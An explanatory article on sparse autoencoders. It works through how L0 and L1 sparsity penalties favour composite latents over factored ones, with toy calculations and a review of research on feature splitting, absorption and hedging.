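# How sparsity penalties and description length price composite and factored codes in sparse autoencoders

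## Two ways to describe the same activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network implements. The autoencoder rewrites each activation, a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. When two nameable things occur together, the list can have an entry for each of them or a single entry for the pair, and both lists may reproduce the activation equally well. Which list training produces depends in good part on how the training objective penalizes the entries in use.

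### Activations as sums of features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token. Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

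The usual alternative is to look for directions instead of neurons. A feature, in the sense needed here, is a property of the input ("this is Arabic script", "this object is blue") that the model, by assumption, represents by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the assumption as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

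where x is the activation, each v is a vector of length one belonging to one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the token. Most of the strengths are zero most of the time. There can be more features than x has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. It works as long as few features are present at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular, because the inner product of x with a feature's direction then gives back roughly that feature's strength.

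How much of a real model fits this picture is disputed. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considers it well supported that networks represent many properties as directions, but much more speculative that they represent everything that way. Comparing two descriptions by sparsity penalty or length requires only the weaker claim, and only for the features being compared.

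### The autoencoder and its loss

Nobody hands the researcher the directions or the strengths, so the autoencoder has to supply both. Its encoder estimates the strengths and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here E is a matrix, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent is a learned unit with an activation f on every token and a decoder direction d. A latent is active on a token when its f is above zero. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of only 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Some papers also call latents "features", which obscures the problem at issue, that latents and features need not match one to one.

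Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets and the decoder directions to minimise, on average over tokens,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum in the second term is L1, the total activation of the latents on that token, and λ weights this sparsity penalty relative to the error. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions with larger errors. The value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how each term is calculated. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the activations.

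L1 is a substitute for L0, the number of latents active on a token, which researchers usually want to keep small and normally report as an average over tokens. L0 provides no useful gradient for training because it stays constant while an activation shrinks from 3 to 0.1 and drops only when the latent switches off. L1 falls steadily as the activation shrinks. However, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be on, which harms the reconstruction.

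L1 also requires a limit on the length of the decoder directions. Without one, training could repeatedly double the length of every direction and halve every activation, which would halve L1 each time without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues therefore hold every decoder direction at length one. Such rescaling doesn't change L0, because a halved activation is still active.

Later designs avoid L1. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so there is no penalty to tune. BatchTopK limits the average over a batch instead, so a token can have more than k active latents if others have fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no usable one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) treats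 the method of enforcing sparsity as the main difference among variants. All of these designs still reward a good reconstruction from few active latents.

### Six latents or nine

Suppose every input to a model has one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle), and the activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents, two of which are active on any input. A dictionary with one latent per coloured shape has nine, only one of which is active. Smith used this example to warn that an overly wide autoencoder might memorise the nine combinations instead of the six underlying directions, and Leask and colleagues used it to explain what they saw in wide dictionaries.

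The six-latent description is a factored code because it uses one active latent for each feature present. The other dictionary's latents are composite latents, also called conjunction latents, because each represents two or more features occurring together.

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input exactly if the encoder can activate the right latents. A short calculation made for this reference confirms that it can, assuming perpendicular directions and features that always have strength 1 when present. Suppose the "blue square" latent's pre-activation is the blue strength plus the square strength minus 1. On a blue square, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the latent is active. On a blue circle it is 0 and on a red circle it is −1, so ReLU keeps the latent off. The latent's decoder direction is the sum of the blue and square directions, scaled to length one, and its activation is scaled up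 to compensate. Since both dictionaries have zero squared error, their losses differ only in the sparsity term, and the composite description has half the L0 of the factored one.

As the number of attributes grows, a composite code saves more active latents relative to a factored code, but it also needs a wider dictionary. With five attributes of three values each, a factored code needs 15 latents, five of which are active, while a fully composite code needs 3⁵ = 243 latents, one of which is active.

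Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, took this example from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on coding in the brain, which compared using one neuron for each coloured shape with using separate neurons for colours and shapes. Olah saw advantages in the first scheme, which can represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusing which colour goes with which shape. It also lets a later neuron respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles. But Olah thought the second scheme was far better for interpretation, because a person can understand a modest number of parts instead of exponentially many combinations.

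The first of those merits does not apply when an autoencoder encodes a purely additive activation. A red circle with a blue square gives red + circle + blue + square, and so does a red square with a blue circle. The two scenes have the same activation, so no dictionary can separate them. The composite dictionary has two equally short descriptions of that activation. In this setting, composite latents shorten the description without adding information about the input.

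That conclusion assumes that the model adds its features. Wattenberg and Viégas survey other schemes, some of which bind features together by multiplication. In one of them, m features can produce up to m² combined directions. If a model did this, "blue square" would have its own direction, distinct from the sum of blue and square, and a latent for it would correspond to something the model represents. An interpretable "blue square" latent is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model has such a direction, because the penalty used to train the autoencoder could also have produced the latent.

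### Where the argument came from

The discussion began with the puzzle of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues reported it in October 2023, from L1-trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did: one favoured letters, one favoured digits, and one responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise.

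Till (2024) offered a different interpretation in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. Bricken and colleagues had found some latents for the word "the" in particular kinds of writing, such as mathematical prose and physics. Till suggested that the model may have separate features for "the", mathematical prose and physics, and that the dictionary uses its extra width for frequent combinations of them. A wider dictionary would then have narrower latents because it has room for rarer and longer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. If so, the sparsity penalty produces the narrow latents, and widening the dictionary would lead away from the true features.

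Till's basic case has two features, A and B, that sometimes occur alone and often occur together. A latent for the pair cannot describe a token that has only A. Till proposed a code with three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. Each token then needs only one active latent, whereas the factored code needs two when A and B occur together. Till also argued that the extra latent could crowd out a rarer feature when width is limited. One reader of the post asked for encoder offsets that would make this work, and another gave an example. With A and B on perpendicular axes, the three latents can compute A minus B, B minus A, and A plus B minus 1. Subtracting 1 keeps the third latent off when only one feature is present at strength 1.

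Till acknowledged a weakness in this argument. A single composite direction fits the pair exactly only if A and B keep a fixed ratio of strengths. If the ratio varies from token to token, the autoencoder must use several composite latents or reconstruct the pair with some error, which makes the saving harder to obtain.

The original observations fit both readings. Bricken and colleagues found that related latents have similar decoder directions and form clusters, but so do composites that share an ingredient. For example, two composites that each add two features and share one of them have a cosine similarity of ½ if all the features are perpendicular and equally strong. A latent for digits in base64 could be a feature in its own right or the sum of a base64 feature and a digit feature. Till's reading does better fit the finding that the refinement from narrow to wide dictionaries was not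 a clean tree, since latents at one width could both split and merge at the next.

Later papers often credit the sparsity argument, loosely, to Wattenberg and Viégas (July 2024). They discussed how a model's own binding mechanisms might multiply features, and hoped for a principled way to "factor" the results, but did not derive composites from a sparsity penalty. Anders, Neo and colleagues had already run an early test of the penalty argument in March 2024, in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using artificial data and a model with two hidden dimensions. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because a constructed dataset of that size settles little about language models, and it can be surprisingly hard to say which directions in it are the true ones.

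Leask and colleagues studied the question in larger dictionaries. They trained eight autoencoders, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and transplanted latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones. Some latents carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and adding them raised L0. Others could replace existing latents, and these swaps lowered L0 on average and improved reconstruction. Several of these replacements resembled more than one latent in the narrower dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

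They then trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. This is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain directions that share parts, but weaker evidence about what those parts are, because 45% of the variance was unexplained and the meta-SAE was itself trained for sparsity, so its latents could be composites too.

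Recent work takes the basic argument as given. *MetaSAEs* (2026) starts by observing that reconstruction plus sparsity does not directly penalise latents that blend features. Martin-Linares and Ling go further and say that sparsity favours "red triangle" over "red" and "triangle" when colour and shape often occur together. This gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength, which depends on whether the objective penalises L0, L1 or description length (the number of bits needed to transmit the activations), or instead sets a fixed limit on the number of active latents. Which of the two descriptions does each objective favour, and by how much?

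## What L0 and L1 charge for a pair of features

A composite latent lowers both the L0 and L1 penalties for a pair of features if each feature has a fixed strength and the dictionary has a spare latent. On every token that contains both features, L0 falls by 1, and L1 falls by about 0.59 if the two directions are perpendicular. If the strengths vary, no exact description keeps the L0 reduction. The L1 reduction is still possible in principle, but an ordinary encoder can achieve it only with extra reconstruction error.

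### Fixed strengths

Let features A and B have unit directions u and v, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. A is present on a fraction p_A of tokens, B on a fraction p_B, and both on a fraction q, the co-occurrence rate. The penalties below were calculated for this reference, assuming that a feature always has strength 1 when present, that the autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly, and that its offset b equals the activation with neither feature present. They also depend heavily on the assumption that the encoder can produce any activations the code requires.

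The factored code has one latent with decoder direction u and one with direction v. Each has activation 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, so counting the active latents gives the same number as summing their activations:

L0 = L1 = p_A + p_B

The three-latent code adds a composite latent whose decoder direction w points along u + v. The squared length of u + v is 1 + 1 + 2c, so its length is √(2 + 2c). Since w itself must have length one, the composite latent needs an activation of √(2 + 2c) to reproduce the pair. The latent for A alone is now active on only p_A − q of the tokens, the latent for B alone on p_B − q, and the composite latent on q. Adding these up gives

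L0 = p_A + p_B − q

L1 = p_A + p_B − q(2 − √(2 + 2c))

With perpendicular directions, c is 0 and the composite latent's activation is √2, or about 1.41, while the factored code's activations total 2. On a joint token (one with both features present), the composite latent therefore saves 29% of the L1 penalty and 50% of the L0 penalty. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), an autoencoder trained with L1 on four perpendicular features represented a pair of them with a single latent whose activation was 1.42, close to the expected 1.41. B never occurred without A in that experiment, so the dictionary did not need a third latent for B alone.

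The L0 saving doesn't depend on the angle between the features, but the L1 saving does:

| Cosine c | Activation of the composite latent | L1 saved per joint token | Share of L1 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 33% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.52 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 3% |

If the two directions partly oppose each other, they partly cancel when added, and the composite latent only has to represent the remainder. In the factored code, the cancellation happens in the decoder, after L1 has penalized both features in full. If the directions nearly coincide, little cancels and the composite saves almost nothing. The toy model in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* with ten features in nine dimensions had cosines of about ±0.1, which the post describes as more crowded than a real language model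 should be. For unrelated features, a reasonable working estimate is therefore that the composite saves between a quarter and a third of the L1 on joint tokens.

Exact reconstruction is a simplification, because an L1 penalty shrinks activations. The composite latent still has the lower loss when shrinkage is included. Under the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λL1, a latent that would need activation m for exact reconstruction is best set to m − λ/2, and it then adds λm − λ²/4 to the loss. Two perpendicular latents at strength 1 therefore add 2λ − λ²/2, while the composite latent adds √2λ − λ²/4. The difference, 0.59λ − λ²/4, is positive for every λ up to 2, where the separate latents switch off. At λ = 0.1, shrinkage reduces the difference by only about 4%.

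The L0 and L1 of a composite latent differ more as more features occur together. If k perpendicular features are all present, the factored code has an L0 and an L1 of k, while a single composite latent has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of √k. For objects with five attributes, such as colour, shape, size, texture and position, the composite reduces L0 from 5 to 1 (80%) and L1 from 5 to 2.24 (55%). If every pair of feature directions has the same cosine c, the composite's activation is √(k + k(k − 1)c), so with five attributes and cosines of 0.1, L1 falls by only 47%.

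L1 also sets no limit on how many features a composite can combine. Including a second feature adds 0.41 to the composite latent's activation, a third adds 0.32 and a fourth 0.27, and the increments keep shrinking, whereas a separate latent would always add 1. However, giving every combination of k features its own latent takes 2ᵏ − 1 latents, and in a dictionary of limited width those latents are then unavailable for other uses.

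### A shorter path to the same point

Replacing two latents with one composite latent lowers L1 because of the triangle inequality, the rule that two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third. Each active latent is like a step in its decoder direction, with a length equal to its activation. L1 is the total length of the steps, while the reconstruction depends only on where they end. A step of one unit east and another of one unit north total 2 units and end 1.41 units from the start. A composite latent reaches the same point in a single step of 1.41 units.

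In symbols, because every decoder direction has length one,

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ ≥ ‖f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ‖

with equality only if all the active latents point the same way. So no exact description of an activation can have an L1 below the activation's own length (measured from the offset b), and a single latent pointing straight at the activation reaches that minimum. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, applies this to any token that activates two latents with different directions. If latents are plentiful, one aligned latent can always replace the two, with equal accuracy and lower L1.

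A composite latent lowers the average L1 penalty even if A and B are statistically independent, in which case q is p_A × p_B. Suppose each feature is present on 1% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on one token in 10,000, and the composite latent reduces the average L1 penalty for the pair by 0.3%. If they always occur together, it reduces the penalty by 29%. A composite latent in a wide dictionary is therefore not by itself evidence that the features are correlated.

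Fixing L0 too low also produces mixed latents, but for a different reason. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that BatchTopK autoencoders mix correlated features when the limit on active latents is too small. Including part of B in a latent for A improves reconstruction there, but only if B's presence is predictable from A's. Under L1, the composite lowers the loss even when B isn't predictable from A.

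*Broken Latents* (chanind and Till, 2024) tested the case of independent features. The data had four perpendicular features, each present on 20% of tokens at strength 1, and the autoencoder had eight latents, four more than it needed. After training, it used the three-latent code for two of the features. One of the spare latents represented both together, and the latents for the individual features stayed off whenever both were present.

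The pair occurs on 4% of tokens, so by the formula above the composite latent lowers the average L1 from 0.80 to about 0.777, a reduction of 3%. A composite for the other two features would have lowered it by the same amount again. The autoencoder did not learn that second composite, although it had spare latents: two were dead and another duplicated an existing one. The formulas therefore show where the loss is lower, but not where a particular training run will end. Without spare latents, the incentive has no effect. When *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gave an autoencoder exactly four latents for four independent features, the autoencoder learned one latent for each.

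### When strengths vary

Real features probably vary in strength rather than being only 0 or 1. If features A and B have directions u and v, and strengths a and b on a given token, the activation is au + bv. A composite latent has a fixed direction and only its strength varies, so it can fit only one ratio of a to b exactly.

The size of the misfit depends on how the strengths are distributed. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and both strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best single direction is the diagonal, halfway between u and v, which leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2. This averages 1/12, or 12.5% of the activation's mean squared length of 2/3. Two composite latents, one for tokens where A is stronger and one for tokens where B is, reduce the unexplained share to 4.9%. Beyond two latents, each doubling cuts the error by roughly a factor of four,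 because the error grows with the square of the angle between the activation and the nearest latent.

The three-latent dictionary has another option, which is exact. The composite latent can carry the part that A and B have in common, and one of the single-feature latents can add the rest:

au + bv = min(a, b)(u + v) + (a − min(a, b))u + (b − min(a, b))v

At most one of the last two terms is above zero. If a is 1 and b is 0.6, the composite latent has activation 0.6 × √2, or 0.85, and the latent for A adds 0.4. The total is 1.25, compared with 1.6 for the factored code.

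The code with the composite latent activates two latents, as the factored code does, unless a and b are exactly equal, so only in that case does it lower L0. It still lowers L1 by (2 − √2) × min(a, b) on every joint token, or by (2 − √(2 + 2c)) × min(a, b) if the directions are not perpendicular. For the uniform strengths of the test case, this reduces the average L1 on joint tokens by 19.5%. The triangle inequality limits any reduction to 23.5%, so one diagonal latent achieves about five sixths of the possible reduction. If the encoder is free to choose any activations, a composite can lower L1 even when the proportion of A to B varies.

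Under L0, the composite saves a latent without losing accuracy only if the two features' strengths, a and b, are at least roughly equal. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, using the composite alone gives an error of (a − b)²/2, and this beats using both single-feature latents when the error is below λ. At λ = 0.02, the strengths must be within 0.2 of each other, which is true of 36% of the joint tokens in the test case. When the strengths differ, the L0 saving reduces accuracy, and it shrinks as the reconstruction gets better.

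*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows a version of the shared-part code emerging in training. When the strength of A varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the composite latent stayed at 1.37 on joint tokens, and the latent for A captured part of the variation. It activated at 0.20 when A had strength 1, at 0.10 when A had strength 0.9, and not at all when A had strength 0.75. With A at strength 1, the joint token has an L1 of 1.57, still well below 2, but its L0 is back to 2. The latent for A in that dictionary responds fully to A alone but barely at all to A with B.

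Varying strengths also make separate features easier to identify in principle, and the uniqueness theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) depends on this variation.

### What a one-layer encoder can compute

All the penalties so far assume the best activations for each token. A standard encoder is more restricted because it computes activations with a single linear map, offsets and a ReLU.

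For fixed strengths this is enough. The encoder can read a and b off the activation with inner products (if the directions are not perpendicular, the inner product with (u − cv)/(1 − c²) gives a, and the mirror image gives b). With perpendicular directions, the three latents are then

- A alone: ReLU(a − b)
- B alone: ReLU(b − a)
- both: √2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

When only A is present, these are 1, 0 and 0. When both are present, they are 0, 0 and √2. When neither is present, all three are 0.

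Apart from the factor √2, these are the weights and offsets from the comments on *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. One reader objected that a token with only A still has a component along u + v, which would activate the composite latent and spoil the reconstruction. The offset of −1 prevents this. The minus signs in the other two latents are just as important, because without them all three latents would be active on a joint token and the composite would save nothing.

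The minus signs also mean that the encoder and decoder must use different directions. The latent for A alone has encoder direction a − b but decoder direction u. An autoencoder with tied weights uses the same direction for both, so it cannot match the untied autoencoder's lower L1 penalty while keeping u as the decoder direction. This fits a second result in *Broken Latents*, where the same eight-latent autoencoder, trained with tied weights on the same independent features, learned four correct latents and the other four died.

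Several of the values before the ReLU in this construction are exactly zero, so slight interference from other features would turn those latents on. Changing the latents to ReLU(1.5a − 2b − 0.5) and √2 × ReLU(1.5(a + b) − 2), with a counterpart of the first for B, fixes this and gives the same activations on all four kinds of token. Each latent that should be off is now at least half a unit below its threshold before any scaling by √2, but fluctuations in a or b have a larger effect on the latents that are on.

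The problem is harder when the strengths a and b vary. The shared-part code needs a latent proportional to min(a, b), which no single ReLU of a linear function plus an offset can compute. The graph of min(a, b) has a crease along the line a = b with positive values on both sides, whereas a ReLU's graph has a crease only where its output reaches zero.

Adding more latents does not help. The following short proof, written for this reference, assumes that A and B can take any strengths a and b from 0 to 1, both alone and together, and that every decoder direction lies at u, at v or between them. Each latent's activation is a convex function of a and b, so its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. To reconstruct A exactly, the latents' contributions along u must add up to a, whose graph is a plane. Convex functions can add up to a plane only if none of them bends. A composite latent must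 also be off whenever A or B is alone, since it would otherwise add the missing feature to the reconstruction. A function that never bends and is zero in both of those situations is zero everywhere, so a composite latent can never activate. The factored code is therefore the only exact one that a ReLU encoder can compute, however many composites the dictionary has room for.

An autoencoder's reconstruction does not have to be exact. If the autoencoder keeps the encoder designed for fixed strengths while the strengths vary uniformly, the composite latent, √2 × ReLU(a + b − 1), misses the half of joint tokens whose strengths add up to less than 1. Lowering its threshold would make it respond to strong cases of A alone. With the original threshold, the mean L1 on joint tokens falls from 1 to 0.57, but the error is 12.5% of the mean squared length, coincidentally the same as for a lone diagonal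 latent. On joint tokens, the factored code with optimally shrunk activations has a lower total loss unless λ is above about 0.28. Training could adjust the weights and do somewhat better, but as λ approaches zero, the best code has to approach an exact one, and the composite latent's activations have to shrink to zero. With fixed strengths, the composite code has the lower total loss at any λ small enough to keep the separate latents on.

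In the comments, Till considered a very wide dictionary with a latent for every possible direction of the activation, only one of which is active at a time. Till doubted that a single layer could keep the latents for neighbouring directions off unless all activations had the same magnitude. The threshold problem just described is the smallest case of this difficulty.

In Dorrell's derivation, the optimal activations for a given dictionary generally require each latent to subtract the contributions of other latents in proportion to the cosine between their decoder directions. A one-layer encoder cannot do this in general, but it can when the decoder directions are perpendicular, and in some cases where no two have a positive cosine. The three-latent dictionary meets neither condition, because the composite direction w has a cosine of 0.71 with both u and v when those are perpendicular. A one-layer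 encoder can still produce the optimal activations for this dictionary when the features have fixed strengths, but that case is an exception.

In the experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), this limit was a smaller problem than the autoencoders' learned directions. The paper compares fixed encoders with an iterative method that solves the sparse coding problem afresh for each activation, testing both on combinations of features that were absent from the training data. The fixed encoders had adapted to the co-occurrences seen in training and did badly on new combinations. The iterative method did not close the gap when it used the autoencoder's own dictionary, but it recovered the features almost perfectly when given the correct one.

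The encoder can affect whether a sparse autoencoder learns composite directions, because training fits the encoder and decoder together and a decoder direction helps only if the encoder can use it. But replacing the encoder after training would leave any composite directions in the decoder unchanged.

### Did L1 produce the composites?

An early experiment on composites under L1 led to a dispute about what an autoencoder should find. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues generated tokens that each had two features, either x₁ or x₂ and either y₁ or y₂, with all four pairs equally common. A small model compressed the four features into two dimensions, placing x₁ opposite x₂ on one axis and y₁ opposite y₂ on the other. The researchers then trained autoencoders on these activations.

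The two features on a token always had equal strength in one dataset and independent strengths in another. In both, the learned decoder directions lay mostly near the diagonals, such as x₂ + y₁, instead of along the axes. Anders and colleagues attributed this to the L1 penalty. They were surprised that the directions matched the diagonals more cleanly when the strengths were independent.

Two commenters disagreed with the interpretation. Shehper argued that the autoencoder receives only the compressed activations, which contain no trace of the axes the experimenters chose. Any two perpendicular lines would describe the plane equally well, so finding four directions along two such lines was a success. Another commenter went further, replying that the diagonals were already the data's main directions of variation in both datasets, so an autoencoder that found them had found the structure that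 was there. This commenter also noted that the diagonals give smaller activations. Anders accepted the criticism and agreed that the true features in the equal-strength dataset were not the intended ones.

The mean L1 of each code can settle part of this. The following values assume four latents, exact reconstruction and features stored at unit length:

| Tokens | One latent per feature | Diagonal latents |
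|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 25% pairs with independent strengths, 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The critics were right about the case where the two features have equal strengths. Every activation then lies exactly on one of the two diagonals, so a diagonal dictionary describes it with a single latent and the lowest L1 any code can achieve. Nothing in those activations gives a reason to prefer the axes, and the diagonals are called "composed" only because of how the experimenters wrote the generating program.

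When the strengths are independent, the activations fill a square evenly. A uniform square has the same variance in every direction, so the reply about directions of variation was mistaken. Both codes are exact and normally use two latents, but L1 is 6% lower on the diagonals. The original explanation was therefore correct for this dataset, although the incentive is small. Shehper's objection doesn't hold here either. The sides of the square are parallel to the axes, and the two coordinates are statistically independent along the axes but not along the diagonals. A method that looked for independent coordinates instead of small activations could therefore recover the original features from the same data.

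In the third row, Anders and colleagues also showed the autoencoder single features on 75% of tokens. Composites still turned up in many runs, which they took as a sign of how persistent the problem was. But the L1 penalty is much lower along the axes in that dataset, so it cannot be the reason, at least if the reconstruction is close to exact. More likely, training stopped at a poor solution. Till, whose argument the experiment was meant to test, had noticed the same thing in the equal-strength runs, where the best solution points exactly along the diagonals and few of the training settings came close to it. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed, in preliminary results, to get stuck less often.

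So in one small study, the same kind of latent had three different causes: the geometry of the data, the L1 penalty and a failure to minimise the loss. The decoder directions alone would not be enough to tell which cause produced a given latent.

The dispute also shows that "true feature" needs a criterion that does not come from the autoencoder. The variables in the generating program, the directions with the lowest L1 and the statistically independent coordinates can all differ, even in two dimensions, and a language model has no known generating program. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* proposed that a true feature should have a clear meaning, play a causal role in the model and be in its most atomic form. Causal tests alone do not establish that a feature is atomic, because adding "blue square" to an activation would change the model's output in an understandable way whether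 or not the model treats blue and square separately.

A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argued that activations alone can show that a set of them factors into two independent parts, but not that the model uses those parts, since later layers might respond only to particular combinations. Deciding between "blue" plus "square" and "blue square" would take evidence about those later layers, such as whether changing the colour affects them in the same way for every shape.

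## Competition for a limited number of latents

The savings calculated so far depend on having a spare latent for the pair. When every latent is already in use, a composite latent replaces another feature's latent, which raises the error on that feature. Under an L1 penalty, this replacement lowers the loss only if the pair is much more common than the displaced feature, about 16 times as common at a moderate λ. Under a fixed limit on active latents, the required ratio ranges from well below 1 to over 100, depending on how tight the limit is.

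### Two common features and a rare one

*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* describes an autoencoder with three latents and activations with three features. A and B are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while C is much rarer. The hoped-for dictionary has one latent per feature. The three-latent code for A and B has a lower penalty, but it leaves no latent for C, so every token with C has a larger reconstruction error. Training minimises the sum of error and penalty, so it favours the dictionary without C when the lower penalty outweighs the extra error. This happens if A and B occur together often enough, C is rare enough and λ is large enough.

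A researcher would find no trace of C in that dictionary, and nothing to mark the third latent as a composite.

Till did not calculate how common the pair has to be. The following threshold, calculated for this reference, assumes perpendicular directions, a strength of 1 for every feature present, an offset b equal to the activation when no features are present, and an encoder that can produce the best activations. Because the directions are perpendicular, the total loss is the loss on C plus the loss on A and B, whether or not C tends to occur with them.

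Without a latent for C, each token with C has a squared error of 1. With one, C adds λ − λ²/4 to the loss, by the shrinkage formula given earlier. The latent for C therefore lowers the loss on each of its tokens by

1 − (λ − λ²/4) = (1 − λ/2)²

The composite latent lowers the loss on each joint token by (2 − √2)λ − λ²/4, the saving derived earlier with shrinkage included. Weighting each amount by how often it applies, the pair wins when

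p_C(1 − λ/2)² < q[(2 − √2)λ − λ²/4]

At λ = 0.1, the left side is 0.9025 × p_C and the right side is 0.0561 × q, so the pair must be about 16 times as common as C to displace it. A pair that occurs on 1% of tokens, such as two independent features that are each present on 10%, displaces C if C occurs on fewer than about 1 token in 1,600.

| λ | Shrinkage of an activation of 1 | Pair must be this many times as common as C | A pair on 1% of tokens displaces C if C is rarer than |
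|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 170 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.03 | 1.5% | 56 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 16 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 4.7 | 1 in 470 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.74 | 1 in 74 |

For small λ, the factor is roughly 1.7/λ. It depends on λ relative to feature strength, so in a real autoencoder the amount of shrinkage is a better guide than the value of λ in the training script.

The benefit of a latent for C grows roughly with the square of C's strength, while the composite's saving grows only in proportion to the strengths of A and B. When λ is 0.1, the pair must be 68 times as common as C for the composite to be the better use of a latent if C has strength 2, but only 3.6 times as common if C has strength 0.5. The features most likely to lose their latents are therefore weak as well as rare.

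An experiment in *Broken Latents* supports the part of the formula that concerns C. Twenty independent features competed for five latents, with strengths that fell from 20 to 1 as their frequencies rose to 30%. The autoencoder learned the five features with the largest product of frequency and squared strength. It learned no composites, as the formula predicts. Even at λ = 0.1, a composite of two of the winning features, with strengths 15 and 14, would have lowered the average loss by less than 0.01, while the least valuable of the five lowered it by about 19.

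That experiment is far from the conditions in which a pair should displace a feature. The toy study by Anders and colleagues did not meet them either, because all four of its features were equally common. Till noted in the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* that testing the claim would require features with very different frequencies. The loss implies that a common pair should displace a rare feature, but these toy experiments do not demonstrate it.

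### Other uses for three latents

The threshold compares only two of the possible dictionaries with three latents. Another has latents for A alone, for A with B, and for C, but none for B alone. When B occurs without A, the composite latent has to stand in for it, which leaves about half of B's squared length unexplained. At λ = 0.1, this dictionary still has a lower loss than the factored code if A is absent from fewer than about 11% of the tokens where B occurs. At λ = 0.01, the limit is about 1%. The calculation fits a finding in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* that, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty, a composite could replace a latent even though the two features did not always occur together.

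In this dictionary, C keeps its latent despite the composite. A composite can even free a latent for another feature, the opposite of what Till feared. *Broken Latents* repeated the experiment with 20 features and five latents, but made the most valuable feature present whenever either of two others was. An autoencoder with tied weights then covered those three features with two mixed latents and used the freed latent for a feature that had previously had none.

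A latent's direction can also include part of a feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and demonstrate it with a single latent and two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly, and the offset b included the average amount of the other. When the second feature occurred only with the first, on 20% of the first's tokens, the latent's direction included the second at about a quarter of the first's weight.

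Squared error causes this leaning because a direction that partly reconstructs both features has a smaller average error than one that leaves out the second. L1 prevents it only in some cases. With a weak positive correlation between the features, the latent leaned at an L1 weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. With a negative correlation, it leaned away from the second feature, and a heavier penalty made no difference.

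If C is rare, tilting A's latent toward it barely changes the threshold. Suppose C occurs only with A, on 1% of A's tokens. A calculation made for this reference shows that the best tilt removes only about 1% of the error caused by leaving C out. If C occurs on 20% of A's tokens, the best tilt removes 24%. Hedging is therefore mainly a problem for fairly common features that don't fit in a narrow dictionary.

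Chanin and colleagues also measured this effect in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The movement fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero.

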